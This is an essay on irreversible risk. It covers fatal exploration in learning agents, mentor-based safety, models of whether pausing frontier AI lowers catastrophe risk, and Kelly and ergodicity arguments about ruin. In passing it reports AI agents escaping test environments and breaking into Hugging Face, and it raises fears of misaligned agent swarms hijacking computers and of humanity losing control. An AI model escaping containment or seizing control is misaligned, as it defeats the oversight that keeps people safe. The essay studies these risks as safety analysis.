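A player with one coin has two machines to choose from and doesn't know which is better. One pays out a coin 90% of the time and the other 60% of the time, and both take a coin otherwise. By the gambler's ruin formula, a player who happens to choose the better machine from the start goes broke 11% of the time. A player who tries the worse machine once, then learns which is better and switches, goes broke 41% of the time. That one wrong choice reduces the player's expected winnings by a third, however many rounds remain, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem, where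 the player can't go broke, it would reduce them by 0.6 coins.

Since no strategy is best everywhere, Riou and colleagues look for one such that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Their strategy sticks with machines that look good until it has built up a reserve, and only then explores properly. The safest machine may not be the most profitable. A machine that wins 10% of the time, loses 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing pays 0.09 coins a round on average. Another that wins 60% of the time and loses 30% of the time pays 0.3. A player who starts with five coins and stays with the first machine goes broke about once in 100,000 games, compared with about once in 32 for the second. It therefore makes sense to build a reserve on the first machine before switching to the second.

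A society could follow this advice by building hospitals and stockpiles before it tries anything that might start an epidemic. But the advice doesn't help with a discovery that would be fatal at any level of wealth, the same problem that made the insurer's reserve inadequate.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers a learner with a much more modest aim than low regret. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. Even an agent in a trap meets this standard if it does as well as the trap allows.

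Even the modest aim of eventually doing well in every possible world is provably deadly for an agent if some plan always carries a fixed risk of destruction. If the agent has tried a plan a thousand times and always had a bad result, there is still a possible world, identical to the real one so far, in which the next attempt brings the highest reward forever. The agent can't ignore that world, so it has to keep trying every plan, infinitely often. If one of those plans carries even a 1% chance of destruction each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts at it, and in the long run its destruction is certain.

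Strictly, the theorem allows one alternative. The agent may lose every opportunity to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They point out that, as psychiatric hospital staff know, a person can kill themselves with just a pen, so someone deprived of every such means has lost much else too. The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the highest possible reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

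No civilization has to meet this standard. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he would never know. A Bayesian agent can also choose never to find out. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that gets half the maximum reward from a familiar action. Another action may start giving the full reward at some unknown time, or may never give any. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the beginning. If it fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1%, and the agent should give up on it permanently.

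Bostrom's technological completion conjecture describes a civilization that can't give up in this way, because it continues until it has every important capability it could reach. Such a civilization might try most things only once, so the theorem doesn't make its ruin certain. But the agent in the theorem dies because it never permanently avoids anything, however strong its suspicions, and this civilization would behave the same way.

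### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can leave things alone. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible descriptions of the world. It takes the most probable descriptions until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, say 95%, and then picks the plan with the best worst case among them.

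The agent's choice can depend on that share. Suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to a world in which an experiment is useful, 36% to one in which it wastes some time, and 4% to one in which it is fatal. If the share is set at 95%, the first two worlds are enough because they total 96%, and the agent may run the experiment without considering the third. At 97%, the agent must also consider the fatal world, and it will refuse if it has any safe alternative.

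Cohen and Hutter prove that with a high enough setting, the agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Its designers don't have to describe the disasters they fear, which helps when nobody knows what those disasters would look like. The proof assumes that one of the descriptions of the world the agent considers is true, and the agent's calculations are far too large for any real computer.

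The guarantee covers welcome events too, so an agent that avoids starting a new plague by avoiding everything unprecedented also won't discover a new vaccine. Anything new has to come from a mentor, such as a human expert, to whom the agent can hand over decisions. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor less and less often, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

### Asking for help

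*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. At every step, the agent meets a new situation and can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes this probability, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the probabilities at every step, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

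Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Without an assumption like this, one mistake in a familiar-looking situation could be fatal.

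Even with it, an agent that asks ever more rarely can be almost certain to fail. The proof divides all possible situations into narrow sections and sets the right action in each independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, an L of 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent has to guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But over some 450,000 wrong guesses, the cumulative hazard is about 11, which gives the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

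This agent could save itself by asking one question per section, which is only 1% of its steps. But any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero will fail on some long enough run with enough sections. If nothing limits how complicated the right behaviour can be, the agent must keep asking at a steady rate forever.

The result is different if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. One version of this condition is that an observer who tried to predict the mentor, and saw the right answer each time, would make only a limited number of mistakes however long the sequence. Plaut and colleagues' agent then needs two rules. It learns to predict the mentor, asking at random moments to check its predictions. It also asks whenever its situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor showed it the action it is about to take. The first rule limits how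 often the agent is wrong, and the second limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. As runs get longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks and the total added chance of catastrophe over the run both fall towards zero.

An agent usually has to achieve something as well as survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading permanently to heaven and the other to hell. An agent choosing alone cannot tell which is which, however clever it is. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those in the earlier paper, an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent and the world never resets.

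The rate of asking may fall extremely slowly. Plaut and colleagues' bound implies that halving the rate takes a run about 16 times as long if one number is enough to describe a situation, and about 4 million times as long if it takes ten. They don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do.

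### Who could be the mentor?

Unlike a surgical robot, which can ask a surgeon for help, a civilization making a discovery for the first time has no predecessor to consult. It has to use substitutes, and each of them can miss a fatal danger.

**Theory** is the only substitute that can give an answer before anyone runs even a small experiment. It correctly ruled out Teller's fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but it also led physicists to predict the wrong yield for Castle Bravo. The chance of such errors limits how much a calculation can reassure us. A calculation might put the risk of ruin at one in a billion. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, and the risk is 1% when it does, the real risk is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. The problem is worse in AI because no theory predicts what a trained system will do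 nearly as well as physics predicts a chain reaction.

Simulation lets people make fatal mistakes without dying. It works fairly well for self-driving cars because engineers know to include pedestrians and icy roads, but they can't include hazards they don't know about. A simulation of Castle Bravo would have given the same wrong yield if it had included the physicists' mistake about lithium. Plaut and colleagues similarly argue that sufficiently general AI agents trained only in the laboratory will inevitably meet new situations once they leave it. An AI system may also get out of the simulation, as OpenAI's agent did in September.

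Smaller models of a technology are the closest thing to a real mentor. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an existing agent that people trust could guide a new one, which might then surpass it. AI laboratories do something similar when they test a small system before training a large one. This depends on local generalization, and similarity can be misleading. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across. They usually carry about the same cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a doctor who relied on their similar size would be badly wrong. Likewise, two AI models might differ by only a few percent in computing power, yet only one could escape its test environment. Developers would need to know in advance to look for that difference in capability.

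**Analogous technologies** can reveal a danger indirectly. The Australian mousepox accident gave a warning about smallpox without putting people at risk, but the published warning also gave readers a method they could copy. For discoveries like this, learning about the danger may itself be the irreversible step. The analogy can also be weak. Nuclear power offers good lessons about strict regulation, but a reactor doesn't help design the next reactor, as an AI system might help design its successor.

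Human experts can supplement all of these by reviewing proposed experiments, but Cohen and colleagues see a weakness in relying on people to veto dangerous actions. An expert may avoid a complicated, disastrous course of action for years only because it never occurs to them, and then fail to recognize the danger when someone else proposes it. A mentor who chooses what to do is therefore safer than one who only objects, which is mostly what scientific review committees do.

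### Learning from near misses

Plaut and colleagues mention that one way to learn without a mentor is from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Someone who survives serious food poisoning is more careful with food afterwards. Their model leaves out this kind of learning, as does the example with the 20% chance of danger, where every accident is fatal.

How much a civilization gains by waiting for a warning depends heavily on the share of accidents that are survivable. Suppose a line of research has a 20% chance of being dangerous, nine out of ten accidents in dangerous research are survivable, and people abandon the research for good after the first accident. Ruin then requires the research to be dangerous and the first accident to be fatal, so its probability can't exceed 20% × 10%, or 2%, however many experiments they run. If only one accident in ten is survivable, the limit is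 18%, close to the 20% limit that applies when accidents give no warning at all.

So knowing what fraction of accidents would be survivable is very valuable, but people can't measure it by counting past accidents, because the record would contain only survivable ones whether the true fraction was 90% or 10%. They have to estimate it from an understanding of how the accidents happen, which means going back to theory, simulation and smaller models.

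Using several of these sources together should help. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of dangers would all miss the same danger less than 1% of the time. But people use theory both to write simulations and to decide what to look for in a small model, so all three may miss a danger that the theory leaves out. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

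## Does delay buy safety?

Theory, simulation and tests on small systems can reveal some dangers before they kill anyone, but all of them take time. The case for delay is that researchers would use the extra months to find and fix problems before anyone builds a more dangerous system. The benefit depends on *safety productivity*, or how much a unit of safety research lowers the hazard, but nobody has measured this.

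### What one month of delay does

Slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds to the state hazard, so it reduces risk only if safety research makes the systems less dangerous in the meantime. Gan calculates the effect for a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching the transition to 30 months by cutting capability research raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points.

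If safety research does work, the effect of a short pause depends on three quantities. Let m be the monthly rate at which research lowers all later hazards, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard from the systems already in use. Each month of pause then lowers the cumulative hazard by about

mA − w.

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By month 16 the formula gives a negative number. The current system is so dangerous by then, and so little development remains, that another month's pause raises the chance of catastrophe.

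Other dangers continue during a pause and add to w. The table shows how productive safety research has to be for a short pause at the start to be worthwhile. The figures, calculated from the formula, are percentages of the productivity in Gan's scenario.

| Dangers that continue during the pause | Full-speed AI risk of 75% | Full-speed AI risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI systems | 2% | 2% |
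| Existing AI systems, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 2% | 3% |
| Existing AI systems, plus ordinary deaths at 2.5% a year | 4% | 25% |

Other threats to civilization hardly affect the case for delay. Deaths from ordinary causes during the delay matter more, so someone who counts only people alive today and thinks the AI risk is fairly low has a reason to hurry. For everyone else, a short early pause is justified even if safety research is rather unproductive. It is much harder to say whether a pause of realistic length would make AI safe enough.

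### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that researchers could now make good use of the time gained by a slowdown. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in serious ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

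Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

However, Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and says the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it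 for capability research. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

Critics think these delays are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that dangerous AI is six model generations away, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution will be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

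In Gan's scenario, a six-week pause by every leading laboratory at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 71%. That reduction is well worth a six-week pause, but most of the risk remains. For the risk to become very small within a year or two, safety research would have to be much more productive than the scenario assumes, or the initial danger much lower.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

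The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four rules that the US government could impose on the leading companies:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of computing power might go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for capability research.
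- **An age limit on research models.** A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, for example.
- **A risk cap.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company, which would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

Minimum shares for safety research are hard to enforce because regulators can't easily tell it from capability research. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that mislabeled capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid sharing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

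The project thinks a well-run risk cap would be the best of the four. Fixed shares add most of their extra time early, but the project expects time to be worth more later, when more capable AI can help with safety. The project admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It also expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates.

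Gan compares versions of these rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of the risk cap ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of the age limit from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Both can raise the risk because they slow development mostly near the end, when the systems in use are already dangerous. A government that doesn't know how productive safety research is would be safer with a rule that moves computing power into safety research early.

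That is also a reason to care where computing power goes during a pause. The think tank IFP suggests that once automated AI research poses severe risks, companies should have incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI capabilities or other research. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if all the computing power serves customers, but at slightly more than twice its usual speed if the capability researchers' share goes to safety research.

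### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows AI down will want to promise that the risk will stay below some limit and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Gan asks when it can keep both promises.

In the scenario, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 0.0492, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies. She also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

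The following calculation shows what those promises require.

1. Without any safety research, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, humanity would lose control after about 11 days on average.
2. That is 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17.2 months.
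4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are 30 months available.
5. If safety research is less productive, it takes proportionally longer. It fits into 30 months only if its productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the value in the scenario.

Raising safety research's share of computing power from the usual 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power it gets. Even the 2.74 figure is generous, because a laboratory that spent all its computing power on safety research would never build the final system.

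Gan therefore proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the laboratory does only safety research. It then follows its full-speed development schedule exactly one year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so the laboratory has four times as much at each stage as it would have had without the delay. Capability research that would have taken 50% of its computing power a year earlier takes only 12.5%, and the other 87.5% goes to safety research.

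This policy meets both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times its value in the scenario. The requirement is higher than 0.57 mainly because development adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard, so researchers need one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can meet both promises.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
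|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then give all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% at a productivity of 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide the spare computing power between safety and customers | 1 | 8% at a productivity of 1 | 4.1% |

This policy greatly reduces risk, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because computing power grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes after development ends. The policy depends on that growth, and the scenario assumes that computing power keeps doubling whatever the laboratory does. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for the additional computing power.

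The ceiling alone guarantees little safety. A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The chance under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### How much rests on guesses

The scenario's most important inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about them and offers them only as an example. They include the 18 months of development, the 75% risk and the one year China would need to catch up. The project also supposes that a risk cap could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause and infers from it how productive safety research must have been.

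The conclusion is quite sensitive to the 40% guess. If the project had guessed 60%, the same method would give a productivity of only about 0.42 of Gan's value, and the project could no longer keep the same two promises under any policy.

The 75% full-speed risk is well above the median estimates of 5% to 10% that Gan notes from surveys of AI researchers, but a lower risk would not raise the required productivity. If the regulator lowered the ceiling in the same proportion as the risk, the required productivity would stay the same. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, it would be easier to meet.

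### Evidence on safety productivity

There is evidence about how well AI does parts of safety research, but no direct evidence of how much a month of that research lowers the chance of losing control of AI.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) reports the most encouraging result. AI agents doing alignment research at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If AI can do this kind of work in large quantities, a month of safety research could soon achieve much more than it used to.

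But each of these failures could be measured, so the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Nobody has a comparable measurement of whether a very capable system would seize control if it had the chance. To make progress on that problem, a researcher has to judge which ideas are promising before seeing results.

AI is much worse at such judgments. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

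Models are doing much better at general AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

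These tests measure different things, so they can't show exactly how far safety research is falling behind. Together they suggest that AI speeds up research most where an experiment gives a clear score. This includes much of capability research and the part of safety research that deals with known, measurable failures. AI may help least with the most dangerous failures. Gan's basic assumption is that capability research becomes ten times as fast by the end, while safety research speeds up only if it gets more computing power. That assumption therefore looks reasonable, although the tests don't confirm it.

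### Will today's knowledge protect tomorrow's systems?

In the scenario, learning first works because anything researchers learn about today's systems protects all later ones equally well. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a reason to doubt that lessons carry over this way. If experiments on 2023 models could teach people so little about 2026 models, experiments on 2026 models might teach them little about superintelligence. Amodei could reply that the important change has already happened, since today's models show the kinds of deception and cheating that people fear from stronger ones. Lifland is not persuaded that a year or two of study would be enough, even with AI doing much of it.

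Gan tests how much this matters by letting knowledge lose value as capability rises. He also considers the possibility that stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. In each case, the laboratory moves the computing power from capability research into safety for 12 months, then resumes at its original pace:

| Safety productivity at the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Risk if the pause starts at once | Best month to start | Risk if it starts then |
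|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

Losing half the knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk. In that case, learn-then-replay would keep both promises only if safety research were more productive than in the scenario.

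The timing makes much less difference. Waiting for stronger models helps noticeably only if they make safety research more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it lowers the risk by only three points. Bostrom's advice to save a pause for the final stage depends on a short burst of very fast safety progress once AGI exists, which is a stronger assumption than any in this table. Someone who doubts that such a burst will happen should pause early, because half the capability gains in the scenario come in the last three months, and a later pause could easily start too late.

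Researchers could roughly estimate how quickly safety knowledge becomes less useful as models grow. They could develop many safety methods on small models, apply each one unchanged to larger models, and record how much of the benefit remains. The estimate would cover only failures that people can measure and models that already exist.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Opponents of a pause often point out that chip factories would keep working, so laboratories would have far more hardware when the pause ended and could advance much faster. This problem is known as a hardware or compute overhang. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. It is less worried about this for a short pause in one country.

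In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual division of computing power finishes development in about 11 months instead of 18. Even if nobody learns anything during the pause, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory spends less time with the most dangerous systems. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 has the opposite effect, because the laboratory waits with a more dangerous system and has less development left to speed up.

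That result assumes that doubling the speed doubles the monthly step hazard. If rushing makes people careless, the hazard might quadruple. With the scenario's other numbers unchanged, the same early pause would then raise the chance of catastrophe by nearly three percentage points. So the overhang objection is right if haste is dangerous in itself and the pause taught researchers very little.

Learn-then-replay avoids the problem by keeping development at its original pace after the pause. But this requires keeping capability research limited to 12.5% of computing power, rather than the usual 50%, for the next 18 months. A looser limit would do much less, because hardware growth offsets much of a cut. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates that halving capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% delays the end of development by only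 about four months.

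## Is expected value the right guide when a loss is permanent?

Even the most productive delay leaves some chance of catastrophe, so people still have to decide what would be worth that risk. The usual method is to compare expected values. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of doubling the value of the future and a 10% chance of ending it. Its expected value is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 times the value of the future without the gamble, so under this method people should accept it. Critics think the method fails when a loss is permanent.

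### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the best-known part of the interview. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a follower of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it.

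Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who is neutral about risk should always play again.

| Rounds | Expected value | Chance of survival | Value if the world survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6 in 10^30 | about 10^30 |

A person can therefore follow expected value at every step and be almost certain to destroy everything. Planning ahead doesn't help, because someone who used the same rule to choose between 100 rounds and none would also choose 100. The rule can't identify a best plan either, because each additional round before stopping raises the expected value, but never stopping makes ruin certain.

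By the standard of expected value, 100 rounds of the game are better than one, so the game doesn't show that repetition turns a good bet into a bad one. Anyone who objects to a 49% chance of ending the world already has a reason to refuse the first round. The result also depends on the prize growing with every win. If each win added one Earth instead of doubling the number, someone maximizing expected value would play once and stop, because the second round would stake two Earths on a 51% chance of three.

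*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people have terrible intuitions about this game, and that there is no real paradox for anyone who fully accepts the premise. The warning about intuitions is fair, because hardly anyone can imagine something a thousand times as good as the whole world. But a better grasp of the prize seems unlikely to make a 6-in-10^30 chance of survival attractive.

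### Choosing a smaller stake

A gambler who can choose the stake has a better option. Suppose he bets a fraction f of his money each time, and a win pays as much as he staked. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so over a long series of bets its logarithm grows by an average of

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per round, where p is the chance of winning. This is largest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. At p = 0.51, he should stake 2%. The rule is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

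| Stake | Average result after 100 rounds | Result with 51 wins and 49 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 4% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 0.000002 |
| 100% | 7.2 | 0 |

Larger stakes raise average wealth but ruin the typical gambler. A Kelly bettor who can divide money as finely as he likes and never borrows can't go bankrupt, because he never bets everything, but he can still lose a great deal. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In the worst simulation, Kelly betting turned $1,000 into $18. With half the Kelly stakes, the worst result was $145.

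If a fall to some level above zero would also end the game, the stakes should be smaller. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a gambler who has to stop at such a level and keeps only a residue. It proves that when wealth moves continuously, the best fixed stake is always below the Kelly stake if the gambler could reach that level in the time available. There is an exception when wealth moves in jumps. Suppose the game ends at 100, and anyone who falls that far gets 90. A gambler with 105 who stakes 22% and loses would have about 82, but he gets 90 instead. Somebody else absorbs part of his loss, so he can gain by betting more than the Kelly stake. The owners of a laboratory close to bankruptcy are in a similar position, since they can't lose more than the company is worth.

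For a civilization, a small stake means a small trial, such as testing a technology in one region. But launching a superintelligence that might escape, or publishing the recipe for a pathogen, can't be done as a small trial, so either act puts everything at stake.

Kelly's rule is no help when every option carries some chance of ruin. Maximizing long-run growth is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, which makes every doubling equally valuable. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so ruin is infinitely bad, every option scores minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues' argument from infinite harm has the same flaw. The curve for years of life that Bostrom borrowed from health economics is much less cautious than the logarithm.

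Giving ruin a small positive value avoids the infinity, but the answer then depends on the value chosen. If a ruined world is worth a thousandth of ours, a double-or-nothing bet raises expected logarithmic utility when the chance of winning is above 91%. If it is worth a millionth, the chance has to be above 95%.

### One path or many

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the mistake is to average over possible outcomes at all. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a coin that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round and is about 130 times its starting level after 100 rounds. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets 50 of each loses 99.5% of their money. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

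A quantity is *ergodic*, roughly, if its average over many players equals its average over time for one player. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but its growth rate is, and Peters and Gell-Mann propose that people should maximize the growth rate. AI agents can also fail to do this. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent trained with a standard method chose how much to stake on this coin. It learned to lose less than it would have by staking everything, but it still tended to end with less than it started with. Staking a quarter of its wealth each time would have given a growth rate of about 0.6% a round.

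Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an average can matter to members of a large group who share their resources. This suggests a variation on Cowen's game in which there are 100 inhabited planets, and each one, including any new ones, flips its own coin every round. The expected number of planets still grows by 2% a round, but the chance that all of them are ever lost is only (0.49/0.51)^100, or about 2%. If one coin flip each round applies to all the planets, ruin is certain in the long run. Humanity has only one planet, and even if it had more, a hostile superintelligence might reach them all.

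Economists reply that the ergodicity argument only restates a choice of utility function. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, gives the example of an investor choosing between a safe asset and stocks that return 4 percentage points more, with a volatility of 20%. To maximize growth, the investor should put 0.04/0.2² = 100% in stocks. Expected utility theory divides that share by γ, which measures how fast extra money loses its value to the investor as wealth grows, so an investor with γ = 2 should put in half. The two approaches agree only when γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility. Peters and Adamou's *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) also matches growth maximization to logarithmic utility when wealth grows by multiplication, but it treats the growth rate as more basic.

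The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that a gambler who maximizes growth will almost certainly finish ahead of those using other strategies after enough rounds. But in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), he argued that this does not make the strategy best for everyone, however long the sequence, because some people may prefer a strategy that does much better in rare cases.

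Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, give an example in which the average growth rate is plainly a bad guide. Someone starts with $10,000 and goes through three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides the money by 1,000 each round, leaving less than a cent. The second multiplies it by ten each round with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing. The second process produces $10 million more than 99.9% of the time, but the first has the higher average growth rate because the rare loss is so extreme. The example is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to apply the growth rule to extinction, since following the rule means rejecting a very good prospect because of a very small chance of near-total loss.

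Peters and Gell-Mann are right that an average can describe an outcome almost nobody experiences, but their argument works best for long series of survivable bets. They say they did not develop their methods for a coin toss after which the player will drop dead, and a single launch that settled humanity's future, for better or worse, would resemble that toss.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Another repair is to put an upper limit on value, or at least on how much it counts in decisions. If the best possible future has a utility of 1, a bet with a 51% chance of winning can't be worth more than 0.51. A civilization that puts its present prospects at 0.6 will refuse the bet, however large the prize.

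A civilization far below the ceiling may behave differently. Suppose the utility of V Earths is V/(V + 1,000), which approaches but never reaches 1. One Earth is then worth about 0.001, and the civilization should accept double or nothing until it has 32 Earths. That takes five wins in a row, so its chance of surviving is 3.5%. Someone who thinks the future could fill whole galaxies will put humanity near the bottom of such a curve, where the ceiling does little to prevent these bets.

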